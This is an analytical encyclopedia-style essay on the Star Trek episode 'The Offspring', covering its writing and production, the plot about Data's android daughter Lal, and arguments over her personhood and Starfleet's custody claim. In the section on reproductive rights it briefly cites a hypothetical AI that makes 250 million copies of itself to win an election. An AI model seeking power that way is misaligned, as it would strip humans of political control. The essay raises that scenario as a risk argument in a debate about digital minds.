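# "The Offspring" (Star Trek: The Next Generation, 1990): Data's Android Daughter and Starfleet's Claim to Her

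## The story, its background and how it was made

"The Offspring" is an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science-fiction television series about the crew of the *Enterprise*, a 24th-century starship. It first aired on 12 March 1990 as the sixteenth episode of the third season. René Echevarria wrote it, and Jonathan Frakes, one of the series' actors, directed it. The *Enterprise* belongs to Starfleet, the exploratory and military service of an interplanetary state called the Federation. Jean-Luc Picard (Patrick Stewart) is the ship's captain. His second officer, Data (Brent Spiner), is an android, a humanlike machine that in this series has a mind of its own. Data has a positronic brain, an artificial brain that the scientist Noonien Soong first built and that nobody since Soong has managed to reproduce. He wants to become more like the humans he serves with and believes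 he cannot feel emotion. In this episode, he builds a second android and raises her as his daughter.

### The hearing over Data

A year earlier, the series had examined Data's legal standing in "The Measure of a Man", which Melinda Snodgrass wrote and which aired on 13 February 1989. In that episode a Starfleet scientist, Commander Bruce Maddox, wants to copy Data's memory into a computer and take him apart to learn how to build more like him. Maddox promises to restore him with his memories intact. Data refuses because he thinks the procedure is riskier than Maddox admits, and because he suspects that the facts in his memory would survive but that the sense of what the experiences were like might not. Faced with an order to comply, he resigns. Maddox replies that Data cannot resign because he is Starfleet's property.

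Captain Phillipa Louvois, Starfleet's legal officer for the region, first rules for Maddox and then grants Picard a formal hearing. She is short of lawyers, so she compels Commander William Riker (Frakes), the ship's first officer and Data's friend, to argue Maddox's side. Riker presents Data as a machine that a man built, and finishes by switching him off in front of the court. During a recess, Guinan (Whoopi Goldberg), who runs the ship's bar, suggests to Picard that if Maddox makes many androids like Data, the result will amount to slavery.

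Picard takes that thought back into the hearing and turns to what makes a being sentient. Maddox's criteria are intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. (In the series, "sentience" means being a self-aware mind with a claim to rights. Philosophers usually use the word for the capacity to feel, which Data says he lacks.) Picard argues that Data is intelligent and self-aware, then asks whether anybody in the room can measure consciousness, and nobody can.

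Louvois rules narrowly that Data is not Starfleet's property and may choose for himself whether to undergo the procedure. She does not find that he is conscious, and concedes that neither she nor anyone else can tell. Because Data is the only android before her, she does not have to decide whether an android built later would have the same right, or what say its maker or Starfleet would have over it. Picard nevertheless speaks in "The Offspring" as if androids' rights were settled. Keith R.A. DeCandido, in Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012), calls the later episode "a sequel of sorts" to the hearing.

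### The plot

Data returns from a cybernetics conference and spends several weeks of his free time working in a locked laboratory. He then invites in the engineer Geordi La Forge, the teenager Wesley Crusher and the ship's counsellor, Deanna Troi, who can sense other people's emotions, and shows them a featureless android that calls him "father". Its name is Lal, Hindi for "beloved". Using a technique from the conference, Data has begun copying pathways from his own brain into Lal's in stages, which the crew call neural transfer. Picard is dismayed that Data consulted no one, and he and Troi disagree about whether Lal is a child. Data lets Lal choose its own sex and appearance. On the holodeck, a room that generates simulated surroundings, Lal considers several thousand possibilities, narrows them to four (a human man, a human woman and two aliens, a Klingon and an Andorian) and becomes a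 human woman.

Lal asks Data what her purpose is, then asks so many more questions that he switches her off in mid-sentence. At school she is too advanced for the younger children and too awkward for the older ones, and they are afraid of her. Data asks Dr Beverly Crusher, Wesley's mother, for advice. She tells him to be there when Lal needs love and attention, and he replies that he can supply only the attention. He then puts Lal to work with Guinan in the bar, where she can watch how people behave. She sees a couple kissing and thinks they are biting each other. A little later she drags Riker, who has just returned from leave and has no idea who she is, across the counter and kisses him. She also says "I've" where Data would say "I have". Data has never mastered contractions, so she has begun to surpass him, though neither of them knows how. This gives her little comfort, and she tells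 him that she can copy what people do but will never know love.

Meanwhile, Starfleet has heard about Lal. Admiral Haftel (Nicolas Coster), from its research branch, arrives to inspect her. He has the authority to take her to a research facility and intends to do so. Lal tells him that she wants to stay. Afterwards she goes to Troi in distress, and Troi is startled to sense real fear in her. While Haftel is ordering Data to give Lal up and Picard is countermanding the order, she walks back to the laboratory, as Data programmed her to do if she malfunctioned. Her brain is in cascade failure, and whenever Data repairs one pathway, another collapses. Haftel works beside him for hours and comes out close to tears. Lal tells her father that she loves him, and Data says he wishes he could feel it with her. "I will feel it for both of us," she answers, according to the transcription on Memory Alpha,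 a fan-written encyclopedia of the series. Data deactivates her, copies her memories into his own brain and returns to his post on the bridge.

### From "Bloodlines" to the shooting script

Echevarria was working as a waiter in New York when he wrote the script in 1989. He had a history degree from Duke University and had spent some years in small theatre productions, according to Memory Alpha's *René Echevarria*, but he had no television credits. He could submit the script because Michael Piller, who took over the writing staff that year, had begun letting people without an agent send in up to two spec scripts, which are written without a commission in the hope of a sale. We Minored in Film's *6 TV Writers Who Owe Their Careers to Star Trek's Open Submission* (2015) puts the number of submissions in the show's final season at more than 5,000, and the staff bought very few.

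Echevarria's script was titled "Bloodlines". In it, Data was Lal's father and the ship's computer was her mother, and they argued, for comedy, over how to raise her. The danger came from the Ferengi, one of the series' recurring alien peoples, and from a computer virus. According to the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2014), Echevarria recalls on the episode's commentary track that the core idea and first half stayed close to his pitch, but the climax changed radically. So Starfleet's claim to Lal, if his version included it, probably did not drive the ending.

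We Minored in Film gives a different account of the story's origin. It says that Echevarria's spec script was about the Reagan-era missile-defence programme, lay unread for months and never reached the screen, and that "The Offspring" was an assignment from staff writers who could not agree on whether Data should show emotion. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Piller remembered "The Offspring" itself as a spec script, and someone at the studio wrote a summary and assessment of "Bloodlines" in October 1989. The policy allowed two submissions, so Echevarria may well have sent two scripts, and the article may have confused them.

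Piller called the script the best spec script he had seen in his career, according to Eruditorum Press' *Reproductive futurism*. But he objected that it was "barely about our people" because it was about Lal, who would be gone the following week. Piller had a general rule against stories in which the crew only watch a guest character's troubles and learn nothing themselves. As Echevarria explained in a 1995 interview with Flanagin (2004), in *STAR TREK*, the reason was that viewers tune in for the continuing characters. Under this rule, "Bloodlines" had to change from Lal's story into the story of Data learning to be a parent, with outsiders threatening the child.

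The series' creator, Gene Roddenberry, and its producer Rick Berman also contributed to the changes. In remarks that Memory Alpha reprints, Piller recalled that they were determined to protect Data's uniqueness, which a second android put at risk. They addressed this by treating parenthood as another human trait that Data would have observed and might want. Data would also know that he was too valuable to Starfleet for his kind to end with him. The finished episode includes this second motive when Data tells Picard that if he were destroyed he would be lost forever, and that Lal assures his continuance.

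The script went from coverage to filming in less than eight weeks. Memory Alpha dates the coverage of "Bloodlines" to 27 October 1989. Four days later the producer David Livingston circulated a one-page memo of disapproving notes. Echevarria then had two weeks to write a new draft, which disappointed the staff. He remembers Piller calling to thank him and say that they would take it from there, because shooting started in five days "or something". Snodgrass, who thought the story too close to her own "The Measure of a Man", did what she called a "page one rewrite", and Piller then rewrote it again. The revised final draft is dated 19 December. Memory Alpha's timeline for 1989 gives 21 December as the second day of filming, so filming presumably began on the 20th, one day after that draft. The episode aired on 12 March 1990, the first day of a week-long window for the local stations that carried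 the series, according to theLogBook.com's *Star Trek* episode guide.

None of the rewriters took a writing credit, as was the custom. Ronald D. Moore, who had himself come in through the open-submission policy, later explained that staff writers had more money and security than freelancers and thought it unbecoming to take a freelancer's credit and residuals (the fees for repeat showings) as well. The credit "written by René Echevarria" therefore covers the work of at least three people, and any particular line may not be his. Snodgrass, who had written Picard's case in the hearing, also reworked this script, in which he appeals to it.

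Money was a large part of the reason for buying a script that needed so much work. According to Echevarria, the production was behind schedule and over budget. Piller saw that this story, set entirely on the *Enterprise*, could be a bottle show, an episode that stays on the standing sets and needs few extra actors or effects. Echevarria thought the crew might shoot it in seven days instead of the usual eight, perhaps even six, and dropping the Ferengi must have helped.

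He did not get a staff job straight after the sale, and accounts differ on when he did. Eruditorum Press says he joined full time the next year. The m0vie blog says he freelanced until the sixth season, returning to repair a troubled script, "Transfigurations", later in the third season and selling another spec script, "I Borg", in the fifth. Flanagin's introduction to the 1995 interview says he was on the writing staff for several years before he became story editor in the sixth season. His credits, one in the fourth season, two in the fifth and five in the sixth, suggest that he freelanced until he joined the staff in 1992.

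### Frakes behind the camera, and two actors as Lal

Frakes had wanted to direct since the first season, when he found that actors spend most of their day on set waiting. He asked Berman for an episode, and Berman told him he would have to go to school first. For most of three years he shadowed the series' directors, including Robert Scheerer, who had directed "The Measure of a Man", as he told Stobie (2022) in *Directing a Drama With Jonathan Frakes*. He felt weakest in editing, so he spent about 300 hours in the editing room and on the dubbing stage, where technicians mix the sound. He also sat in on casting sessions and effects meetings, took seminars and read textbooks. He called this training "Paramount University", after the studio. One day when he had no scenes, he thought of staying at home, but he went in after his future wife, Genie Francis, told him that this was exactly what Berman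 was waiting for.

Leonard Nimoy and William Shatner, from the original *Star Trek*, had directed films in the franchise, but no cast member had yet directed one of its television episodes. A bottle show was a sensible place to start because it didn't require inventing an alien culture. It also helped that Riker is on leave for most of the story, so Frakes appears in only two scenes.

Two performers play Lal. Leonard Crofoot, an actor, dancer and choreographer who had appeared in an earlier episode, plays the featureless android of the opening scenes. According to TrekToday, he owed the role to Frakes. He had almost no dialogue, so he had to build the character through movement. In remarks that StarTrek.com reprinted in *"The Offspring"... 26 Years Later* (2016), he said that as Data's child he needed to be "a bit like him in my movement" but also a separate being with its own life. The crew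 filmed him against a blue screen for the holodeck sequence, in which other actors appear briefly as the forms that Lal turns down. Hallie Todd plays Lal once Lal has chosen a form. DeCandido points out that Todd has less than forty minutes to get from the first clumsy lessons to the breakdown.

In the script, Guinan was to begin explaining sex to Lal with the words "When a man and a woman are in love". During filming, Goldberg refused to say this and changed "a man and a woman" to "two people". The research assistant Richard Arnold remembered her objecting that the show was "beyond that". People on the set then decided to put a same-sex couple holding hands at a background table. Somebody telephoned the production office, and Livingston, the producer who had written the disapproving memo in October, came down to make sure it did not happen.

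## Is Lal a child, an invention or a person?

### How Data makes and teaches her

The hard part of building another android like Data had always been the brain. As DeCandido notes in his review of "The Measure of a Man", nobody could make one without knowing how to maintain the electron resistance across its neural filaments. At the cybernetics conference, Data hears about a new technique, submicron matrix transfer, and realises he could use it to copy complex pathways from his own brain into a new one. He starts programming Lal before leaving.

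After the first neural transfer, Lal can speak, but when Troi asks how it is, it gives Data's stock reply that it is functioning within normal parameters. Alan Shapiro writes in his essay *The Offspring* that a second transfer improves her coordination, and that after a third she takes up problems in logic, aesthetics and metaphysics. Data records a 12 per cent gain in coordination in his log.

The transfers give Lal a vast amount of information, but she struggles to match it to what is in front of her, so Data also has to teach her. He shows her how to blink, drink and smell a flower. When he shows her a painting, apparently Piet Mondrian's *Tableau I*, she identifies it as colours that somebody made by putting pigment on a surface. When Wesley throws her a ball, she raises her hands seconds after it has bounced off her. Data's log describes her as learning to supplement her innate android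 behaviour with simulated human responses. He adds that watching her is almost like learning things over again himself.

Wesley suggests that Lal go to school. Data sees no need for it, since he has already given her the sum of human knowledge, but Wesley thinks she could learn from being with children near her own age. Lal is a few weeks old at most, so none of the pupils are actually her age. School goes badly, and Data has to explain the difference between laughing with someone and laughing at them, and why people fear what is new. Lal says she does not wish to be different. Dr Crusher suggests that Data tell Lal how hard he found it to fit in, which he had kept from her in case it discouraged her.

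Data is completing the last transfers when he takes Lal to the bar. Guinan teaches her that the most important part of the job is listening. When asked how she is, Lal starts to give her stock reply, stops, and says that she is fine, thank you.

### The equal-treatment argument

When Picard first sees Lal, he tells Data that he would like to have been consulted. Data replies that he has not observed anyone else on board consulting Picard about their procreation. The m0vie blog takes this as Data politely pointing out a double standard. Spelled out, his equal-treatment argument runs:

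1. Crew members need no permission to have children.
2. Data has the same rights as other crew members.
3. Building Lal is procreation.
4. So Data needed no permission to build Lal.

Nobody in the episode disputes that the crew may have children without asking permission. But Picard asked only to be consulted, so Data could be right that he didn't need permission and still have been wrong not to talk to Picard first.

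Data's claim to the same rights as the others is less clear than he assumes. Louvois's ruling let him refuse what somebody else wanted to do to his body, which does not automatically give him a right to make another being. But Data can still shift the burden of proof. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015), a philosophical paper that mentions *Star Trek*'s robots but not this episode, proposes the Difference Test, under which anyone who gives one kind of being more moral consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. If La Forge could have a child without asking, Picard needs to say what is different about Data, and after the hearing he can hardly answer that Data is a machine.

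He says instead that Lal is one. Picard tells Troi that Lal is an invention, if an extraordinary one. He cannot see why anyone would use the word "child" for an android that stands five feet tall, learns by heuristics and is ten times as strong as a man. Troi asks why biology rather than technology should decide the matter. Data has made a new life out of his own being, she says, and to her that suggests a child. She adds that Picard has never been a parent. (She has, briefly, in the second-season episode "The Child".)

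Troi's question is a good one, though the jab about parenthood proves nothing. Height and strength are poor reasons to deny that somebody is a child. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties bear directly on a being's moral status, and that its body matters only through its effect on those. They count parenthood among the social relationships that might be relevant. If it is relevant, the fact that Data is raising Lal as his daughter is part of the case for treating her as one.

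Picard also undercuts his own position. When he calls Data in to explain himself, Data offers to switch Lal off, and Picard angrily tells him that he can't turn her on and off like a machine. If Picard thought of Lal as an invention, he would have no reason to mind. He then says that he is talking about "the extraordinary consequences of creating new life", not about parenting. When Data asks whether that describes becoming a parent, Picard puts his head in his hands.

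It is a good line, but it doesn't resolve Picard's worry. Unlike another human baby, Lal might give Starfleet a new kind of officer to manufacture. Shapiro thinks Picard is anxious about Starfleet's research division because of this prospect of mass-producing sentient androids.

Philosophers who write about artificial minds have their own reasons to doubt that making one is just another way of having a baby. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which is about conscious software in general and not Lal, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software can reproduce exactly and quickly. The number of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially until something such as a hardware shortage stopped it. An owner who deleted one mind could immediately replace it with a finished copy of the latest version, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby.

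*Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, a post on the writer Eric James Stone's website, uses Data as an example of the kind of AI it means. Stone imagines a seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president of the United States and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, the copies are all old enough to vote for it. Stone argues that humans would become an irrelevant minority if AIs had both the vote and an unlimited right to reproduce.

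A maker can also design a mind more fully than any parent can design a baby. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of minimum standards for the kinds of mind people may create, including a ban on simulating living people without their consent. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that it would not always be appropriate to apply current human norms to digital minds unchanged. The rule that nobody needs permission to have a child looks like one that might need to change.

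None of this is a strong objection to Lal herself. Data built one android, over several weeks, and could not keep her alive. But by his argument, if he needed no permission to build Lal, he would need none to build a hundredth android either. Nobody rations human children on the *Enterprise* or needs to, because pregnancy is slow and parents cannot choose what their child will be like. The crew's freedom to have children may depend on those facts.

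Picard could therefore have proposed a rule that anyone, human or android, must consult the captain before building a mind. Data's best reply is probably that this rule would still mainly affect him, since building a child is the only known way he can have one, but he never makes this argument.

Being able to design a mind also increases what its maker owes it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that we would owe more to human-grade AIs of our own making than to human strangers, with obligations like those of "parent to child or god to creature". Schwitzgebel's reason, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), is that the makers of conscious robots would be "substantially responsible for their welfare". *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) extends the idea to artificial life more broadly and compares the relationship to that of an owner and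 pet or a parent and child.

These works do not discuss Lal, but if they are right, Picard and Troi are arguing over a false choice, because Lal can be both Data's invention and someone he has a parent's obligations to. Data would have those obligations even if he should have asked before building her.

### Self-awareness before feeling

Whether Lal is a person, a being with rights of her own whom nobody can own, depends on more than whether she is somebody's child. The episode shows several signs that she has a mind, and some are stronger evidence of personhood than others.

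Lal begins by asking what her purpose is, where she came from, and why she is herself instead of someone else. Data tells her that their function is to contribute in a positive way to the world they live in. He doesn't answer the other questions, but he is pleased by them. He says she is truly becoming sentient because she has developed the awareness to question and examine her own perceptions. He is describing self-awareness, one of the criteria from the hearing, and does not mention feeling.

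Lal's use of "I've" is weaker evidence than the characters' surprise suggests, because Data is self-aware even though he cannot master contractions. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's review of the episode, points out that Data used them routinely early in the first season. The contraction does suggest that Lal is more than a duplicate of Data. In Shapiro's account, their brains are "algorithmically identical" but differ slightly at the quantum level.

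Lal also wants not to be different, and she tells Haftel and Picard that she wants to stay aboard. A being can have preferences without feeling anything. Shulman and Bostrom note that if preferences are just part of a convenient way to explain goal-directed behaviour, digital minds could clearly have them, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. On that view, Haftel could act against Lal's interests even if she had no feelings.

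Lal then shows fear. She goes to Troi's quarters, clutches her abdomen and says that this is what it is to feel. Such a claim would be hard to assess from anyone, and it is harder from Lal because she has spent her short life learning to simulate human responses. Grech, Scerri and Zammit, in *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, draw on the philosopher Ned Block to describe the same difficulty with Data. He behaves as if he were conscious, but his body shares none of the brain processes that accompany consciousness in humans, so it is unclear what could justify concluding that he is or isn't conscious. They think the series deliberately never reveals the answer.

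With Lal, the writers get round this by having Troi sense her fear directly. The m0vie blog finds it "a bit weird" that Troi should have the final say on Lal's emotions, but her reading is at least better evidence than Louvois had. The only evidence of Lal's love, at the very end, is Lal's own word, though after the fear there is little reason to doubt it.

Data calls Lal sentient well before she goes to Troi. Between those scenes she tells him she will never know love, so she believes she cannot feel. Before anyone has detected an emotion in her, Picard also tells Haftel that Data and Lal are living, sentient beings with rights. In the story, then, self-awareness is enough for rights, even without feeling.

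Mark Oshiro, reviewing the episode on Mark Watches, links sentience to emotion when he writes that Lal becomes "far more sentient" than Data as her emotions appear. That is closer to how philosophers use the word, and the choice of meaning can affect when Lal's claim to moral status begins. Schwitzgebel and Garza leave open which capacities ground moral status. On a broadly Kantian view, rational capacities matter most, and Lal has a strong claim as soon as she can reason about her own existence. On a broadly utilitarian view, the capacity for pleasure and pain matters most, and her claim may date only from the last day or so of her life. It may also have begun earlier without anyone noticing, since Shapiro thinks that her suffering started with her loneliness at school.

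Data's own conduct is the most awkward evidence against his claim to treat Lal as a child. Just after telling her that her questions show she is becoming sentient, he switches her off mid-sentence when she asks several more. Picard has already told him that he can't treat her this way. Riker had also switched Data off in court, to argue that Data was only a machine.

The scene is partly a joke about worn-out parents, and Data's action is partly defensible. Switching Lal off does her no apparent harm, and she wakes with her memory intact, so he may think of it as putting her to bed. But unlike a child in bed, Lal can't get up on her own, and Data silences her because he has run out of answers, not for her benefit. He would not accept being switched off by a crewmate who found his questions tiresome.

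Lal can still be Data's child even though he misused his power over her, since human parents misuse theirs too. But being her father cannot justify everything he is able to do to her. Human parents cannot switch off their children, so Data could not have learned from watching them when not to use Lal's off switch.

### Why Lal breaks down

In the episode, Lal becomes afraid right after her interview with Haftel, and then her cascade failure begins. The natural reading is that the threat of losing her father killed her. Oshiro reads it this way, writing that the attempt to separate them was so traumatising that her brain overloaded.

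But other children survive such a fright, and the crew's description of the breakdown suggests a fault in the brain itself. Picard calls the malfunction emotional awareness. DeCandido treats Lal's emotion as a symptom of the cascade failure, which would mean that she felt because her brain was already failing. Her unexplained use of contractions partly fits this reading, since it shows that her brain had diverged from Data's before Haftel arrived.

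In his comment, Bennett says Lal reminds him of Rayna, an android in the original *Star Trek* whose first real emotional crisis also killed her. He speculates that Soong left emotion out of Data because earlier positronic brains had failed in the same way. The episode doesn't confirm this, but it would explain why Lal's new capacity for emotion was so dangerous.

Lal most likely died because her brain could not cope with strong emotion, and the fear caused by Haftel's plan was the first strong emotion she had. Who is to blame depends on how fragile she was. If any strong feeling would have destroyed her, falling in love might have done so a year later, and the fault lies in how Data built her. If she only needed time to mature, Haftel's hurry looks much worse. Haftel says only that it wasn't meant to be when he comes out of the laboratory, and the characters never find out which explanation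 is right.

Shapiro attributes Lal's death mainly to her education rather than to separation. In his reading, Data survives because he pursues humanity without ever reaching it, living as an android who imitates humans. He taught Lal how to imitate humans but neglected to teach her how to live as an android. She took the goal of becoming human literally and died because she came too close to it.

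The training log supports the part about education, because almost everything Data records there is practice in seeming human. When Lal asks why he keeps imitating humans if it only reminds him that he is incomplete, he tells her that the struggle matters more than the goal. Shapiro thinks this speech comes too late. Lal's last words are a list of things she has learned, ending with "female" and "human", and she never calls herself an android.

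However, the theory doesn't fit the plot well as an explanation of Lal's death. She answers Data's speech by calling him wise and taking his hand, so she seems to have understood it. Her fear is also involuntary, arising when a stranger proposes to take her away. Shapiro is more persuasive about what Data failed to offer her than about why her pathways collapsed.

Data let Lal choose her appearance, but he never seriously raised with her the possibility of not trying to be human. That failure would matter even if she had lived. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza want designed minds to be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose.

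Michael A. Burstein, another commenter under DeCandido's review, writes that he saw Lal's death coming very early, because the actress was not going to join the cast and, if Lal had lived, Data would have known how to build more androids. Her death also spares the writers from having to address copying and custody.

### What Data keeps of her

On the bridge, Data reports that Lal suffered complete neural system failure at 1300 hours. Picard offers the crew's sympathy. Data thanks him but says that Lal is still here. Her presence so enriched his life, he explains, that he could not let her pass into oblivion, so he transferred her memories into himself. DeCandido writes that she will live on, rightly qualifying this with "in a manner of speaking".

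Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, each with all the memories of the original. If somebody kills one of the five ten minutes later, the death seems less tragic than that of a being who never split, because four others very like the victim are still alive. Lal has no such survivor. Data has her memories, but nobody is left who asks the questions she asked or wants what she wanted. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the same person running twice. That question could arise for Lal only if somebody put her memories into a working brain of her own.

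Data feared a similar loss from Maddox's procedure, which he thought might preserve the facts of his memories but not the sense of what living through them was like. Lal's last experience was of loving him, a feeling he could not share. By his own standard, he may now have a complete record of that love without knowing what it was like.

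## Who may decide what happens to Lal?

When Lal breaks down, Data and Starfleet are disputing her custody, the authority to decide where she lives and who raises her. Haftel wants to take her to a research annex on the planet Galor IV and leave Data behind. When he first raises this from a distance, Picard persuades him to let her stay for the time being. Haftel then comes to inspect the situation himself, with the power to remove her if he is not satisfied, so the research branch that wants Lal also judges whether it should have her. According to Memory Alpha, Picard realises that Haftel has already made up his mind and has come to justify his opinion, and DeCandido calls the inspection a show.

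Haftel nevertheless has a case, and parts of it are better than the replies he gets.

### Haftel's arguments

Haftel begins by arguing that Lal may be a pivotal step in the development of artificial intelligence and that such work needs controlled procedures. In Shapiro's account, he wants cybernetics specialists to look after her in a supervised clinical setting. In Memory Alpha's summary, Haftel asks for the work to continue in isolation, while in Shapiro's account he complains that Data works in isolation. Shapiro's version is the better argument, because Data did build Lal alone behind a locked door, and outside specialists might catch what he misses.

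Data replies that Lal can learn from his experience and his mistakes. He could have added that he knows more about her brain than any specialist does, because he built it. Haftel still has a reasonable point about second opinions, but that is a reason to give Data help, and Haftel's specialists could have come to the *Enterprise*, as he did. Data could also have gone with Lal to Galor IV. Haftel doesn't want that because, according to DeCandido, he fears that Data's presence might hold back her development. So the case for separating them depends on Haftel's doubts about Data.

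Haftel argues that Data cannot judge how working in the bar will affect Lal because he has never "mastered human cultural and behavioral norms". He also worries that she may copy Data instead of humans. When Data realizes that the admiral is questioning his ability as a parent, he asks Picard whether Haftel has children, and Picard says he believes so. Data then wonders how much experience Haftel had as a parent when his first child was born.

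This is a fair answer to the charge that Data is inexperienced, but a weaker answer to the charge that he is incapable. New human parents usually learn what they need to know, whereas Data has studied people for most of his life without mastering their ways. Haftel's plan has the same weakness, though. If Lal needs to learn how people behave, she will learn more in a bar full of people than in a laboratory. Haftel is indignant that a being capable of sixty trillion calculations a second is waiting on tables, but she is already good at calculation. Guinan tells him that her customers generally behave themselves and that she asks them to leave when they don't. Data has also had to learn to live among humans as an android, which nobody on Galor IV has done.

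Haftel's next argument is about risk. Picard asks him to keep Data and Lal together during the formative stages of her development. Haftel answers that if mistakes are made, the damage might be irreparable, and Picard says he is convinced it will be irreparable if they are separated. In *Parental Androids*, a linguistic study of android parents on television, Franceschi and Romanzi (2023) note that Haftel says "might" where Picard says "will". They read Picard's certainty as a show of support for Data, but it isn't evidence. Neither man has seen anyone raise an android child, so Haftel's wording better fits what they know.

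Their ignorance is still a reason to prefer Picard's proposal. Starfleet could move Lal later if things went badly aboard the Enterprise, but it might be unable to undo the harm of taking her from her father now. Haftel considers the mistakes Data might make but not those his own specialists might make. The blog Thoughts from the Mountaintop (2020) likens him to a child-protection worker who arrives already knowing what is best for the child. A real child-protection worker would normally have to show that the child was in danger, not just that experts might do better. Haftel disapproves of Lal's job but finds no sign of neglect.

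He is on firmer ground when he turns to the ship. DeCandido notes that Haftel turns Data's hope of continuance through Lal against him: if their kind is to survive, its only two members should not live on the same starship, least of all one that gets into firefights. (Soong had built an earlier android, Lore, but Data believes he is lost.)

Nobody really answers Haftel's argument that losing the *Enterprise* could mean losing both androids. Data could reply that Starfleet accepts the same danger to the human families aboard, but humanity would survive the loss of the ship and, as far as anyone aboard knows, androids like Data would not. Haftel has a good reason for Data and Lal to live apart, or for both to leave. He has not shown that Lal should be the one to go, or that she should go to a research annex. He also treats her as a spare for Data, although Data invited that by describing her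 as his continuance.

Finally, Haftel appeals to Data as one parent to another and says that all parents must eventually let their children go for the children's own good. Picard replies that this is not the time, because Lal depends on Data. His answer is sufficient because Lal is a few weeks old and has already told Haftel when she expects to be ready.

### Lal's interview

She tells him this in the ship's observation lounge, with Picard present, after he has summoned her from the bar. Haftel starts by saying how excited Starfleet is about meeting her. She asks if she has done something wrong. He assures her that he only wants to broaden her experience, since there is a limit to what she can learn on a starship. Lal agrees and says she will relocate once she has learned everything she can on the ship.

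Haftel tells Lal that this is not the natural conclusion, but it follows well enough from what he said. Picard tries to ease the tension by mentioning the advantages of going away. Haftel adds that he has great respect for Data, and Lal observes that he does not speak of her father with respect. Picard asks her what she thinks of Data's teaching and what she wants, and she says she wants to stay.

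Shapiro writes that Haftel calls Lal's answers "adversarial", advises her to be more selective about the thoughts she voices, and believes that her father's will controls her. His suspicion has some basis, since Lal has known only one home and one parent, and a human child in her place would probably also ask to stay. Human courts may listen to a small child without letting the child decide. But Lal has no way to change Haftel's mind, because he takes her disagreement as a sign of Data's influence. And if she is too young for her wishes to count, she presumably still needs her father.

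### Attention without love

Data himself raises the most serious doubt about him as a father when he tells Dr Crusher that he can give Lal attention but not love. After he leaves, Crusher says, "Now why do I find that so hard to believe?" The m0vie blog raises the possibility that Data lacks the self-awareness to recognise his own humanity. DeCandido thinks Spiner's acting, particularly his expressions while Data is teaching Lal, disproves the idea that Data has no emotions. Haftel reaches a similar view in the laboratory, where he sees that Data's hands are moving faster than he can follow and that Data will not give up.

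None of this proves that Data loves Lal, because a being without feelings might work just as hard to save something it had decided to save. But the custody dispute depends more on what Lal needs from Data than on what he feels. The study by Franceschi and Romanzi is useful on this point.

They read the language of three series using care theory, a branch of feminist ethics that starts from relationships of care instead of general moral rules. They draw on the philosopher Nel Noddings, who holds that good care depends on "receptive attention", or listening closely enough to find out what the other person needs. Noddings also allows that when something disrupts the relationship, people can care through a considered ethical choice instead of from spontaneous love. On this view, a caring relationship exists only if the person cared for recognises the care.

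Data does well by this standard. The attention he offers Lal in place of love is close to the centre of what Noddings means by care. He notices that Lal is unhappy at school, asks a more experienced parent for help, and acts on some of her advice. His worst failure, switching Lal off, is also a failure of attention. Lal calls him father, takes his hand and, when she is dying, thanks him for her life. Her recognition shows that the relationship is real, but not that he is a good enough parent, since children also grow attached to bad ones.

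Franceschi and Romanzi studied how characters talk in three episodes of *The Next Generation*, seven of *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009) and all ten episodes of the first season of *Raised by Wolves* (2020–2022), in which two androids bring up human children on a distant planet. They used the Discourse-Historical Approach, which examines how speakers name and describe people and how they justify treating them differently. They identified five recurring types of argument. Two came from earlier research: that a danger calls for action, and that a decision should respect human rights. They inferred the other three from the series: that programmed behaviour is not genuine, that those outside the dominant religion have no soul or personhood, and that anyone who can't procreate naturally is inferior.

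One study found that children generally accept their android carers by calling them mother or father, while adults outside the relationship question or reject those words. Picard at first calls Lal an invention, but when he later argues with Starfleet, he says that she is Data's child in Data's eyes and that he respects this. Haftel uses the word "family" almost sarcastically when he asks whether they are really talking about breaking one up and whether that isn't a sentimental way to think about androids.

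Franceschi and Romanzi find more broadly that those in power use the language of care to control people they regard as lesser. They compare the three series with governments' removal of Indigenous children to boarding schools in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with campaigns against same-sex parents in the name of the children. Haftel fits part of this pattern because he claims to know what is best for somebody else's child, and Starfleet stands to gain if people believe him.

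But the two scholars chose these episodes for their theme, so their close reading can show how such arguments work but not how common they are. The comparison also fits Lal less well than the *Battlestar Galactica* child, whom human leaders take from her mother because they think she may help the enemy. Haftel is worried about damage to Lal rather than any threat from her. Franceschi and Romanzi suggest that the authorities in all three series want to stop androids from forming independent communities. "The Offspring" shows little sign of this, and Starfleet would probably welcome more androids if it could supervise them.

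### The order and Picard's refusal

Theme Ontology's *The Offspring story*, an entry in a catalogue of themes in fiction, raises two questions about android rights: whether Data has parental rights over Lal, and whether Lal has a right to choose her own fate. Haftel's order adds a third question, whether an officer must obey. The characters can treat these questions as one because Data and Lal happen to want the same thing. If Lal had wanted to go to Galor IV, her right to choose would have conflicted with Data's claim, as her father, to keep her aboard.

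Speaking as Lal's father, Data tells Haftel he had hoped she would one day enter Starfleet Academy, as a way of giving something back for all Starfleet has given him. But he says that she is his child, and that volunteering to give her up would violate every lesson he has learned about human parenting. He considers it his duty to guide her to maturity, and says nobody can relieve him of it.

Data makes his claim to Lal more modest and easier to defend by speaking of a duty. A duty to raise a child gives parents authority only for the child's sake, and only until the child no longer needs it. Nobody knows when Lal would reach that point. A human timetable doesn't help, because she is a few weeks old and already questions her own existence, and neither Data nor Picard proposes another.

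Haftel then stops asking and orders Data to hand Lal over. In DeCandido's account, Data obeys until Picard countermands the order, and the m0vie blog also thinks he appears willing to comply. This is odd, because Data has just said that nobody can relieve him of his obligation. He resigned when Maddox wanted to take him apart, but he does not try that for Lal. His commission can at most explain why he must follow an admiral's orders, and it gives Haftel no right to Lal, who has never joined Starfleet.

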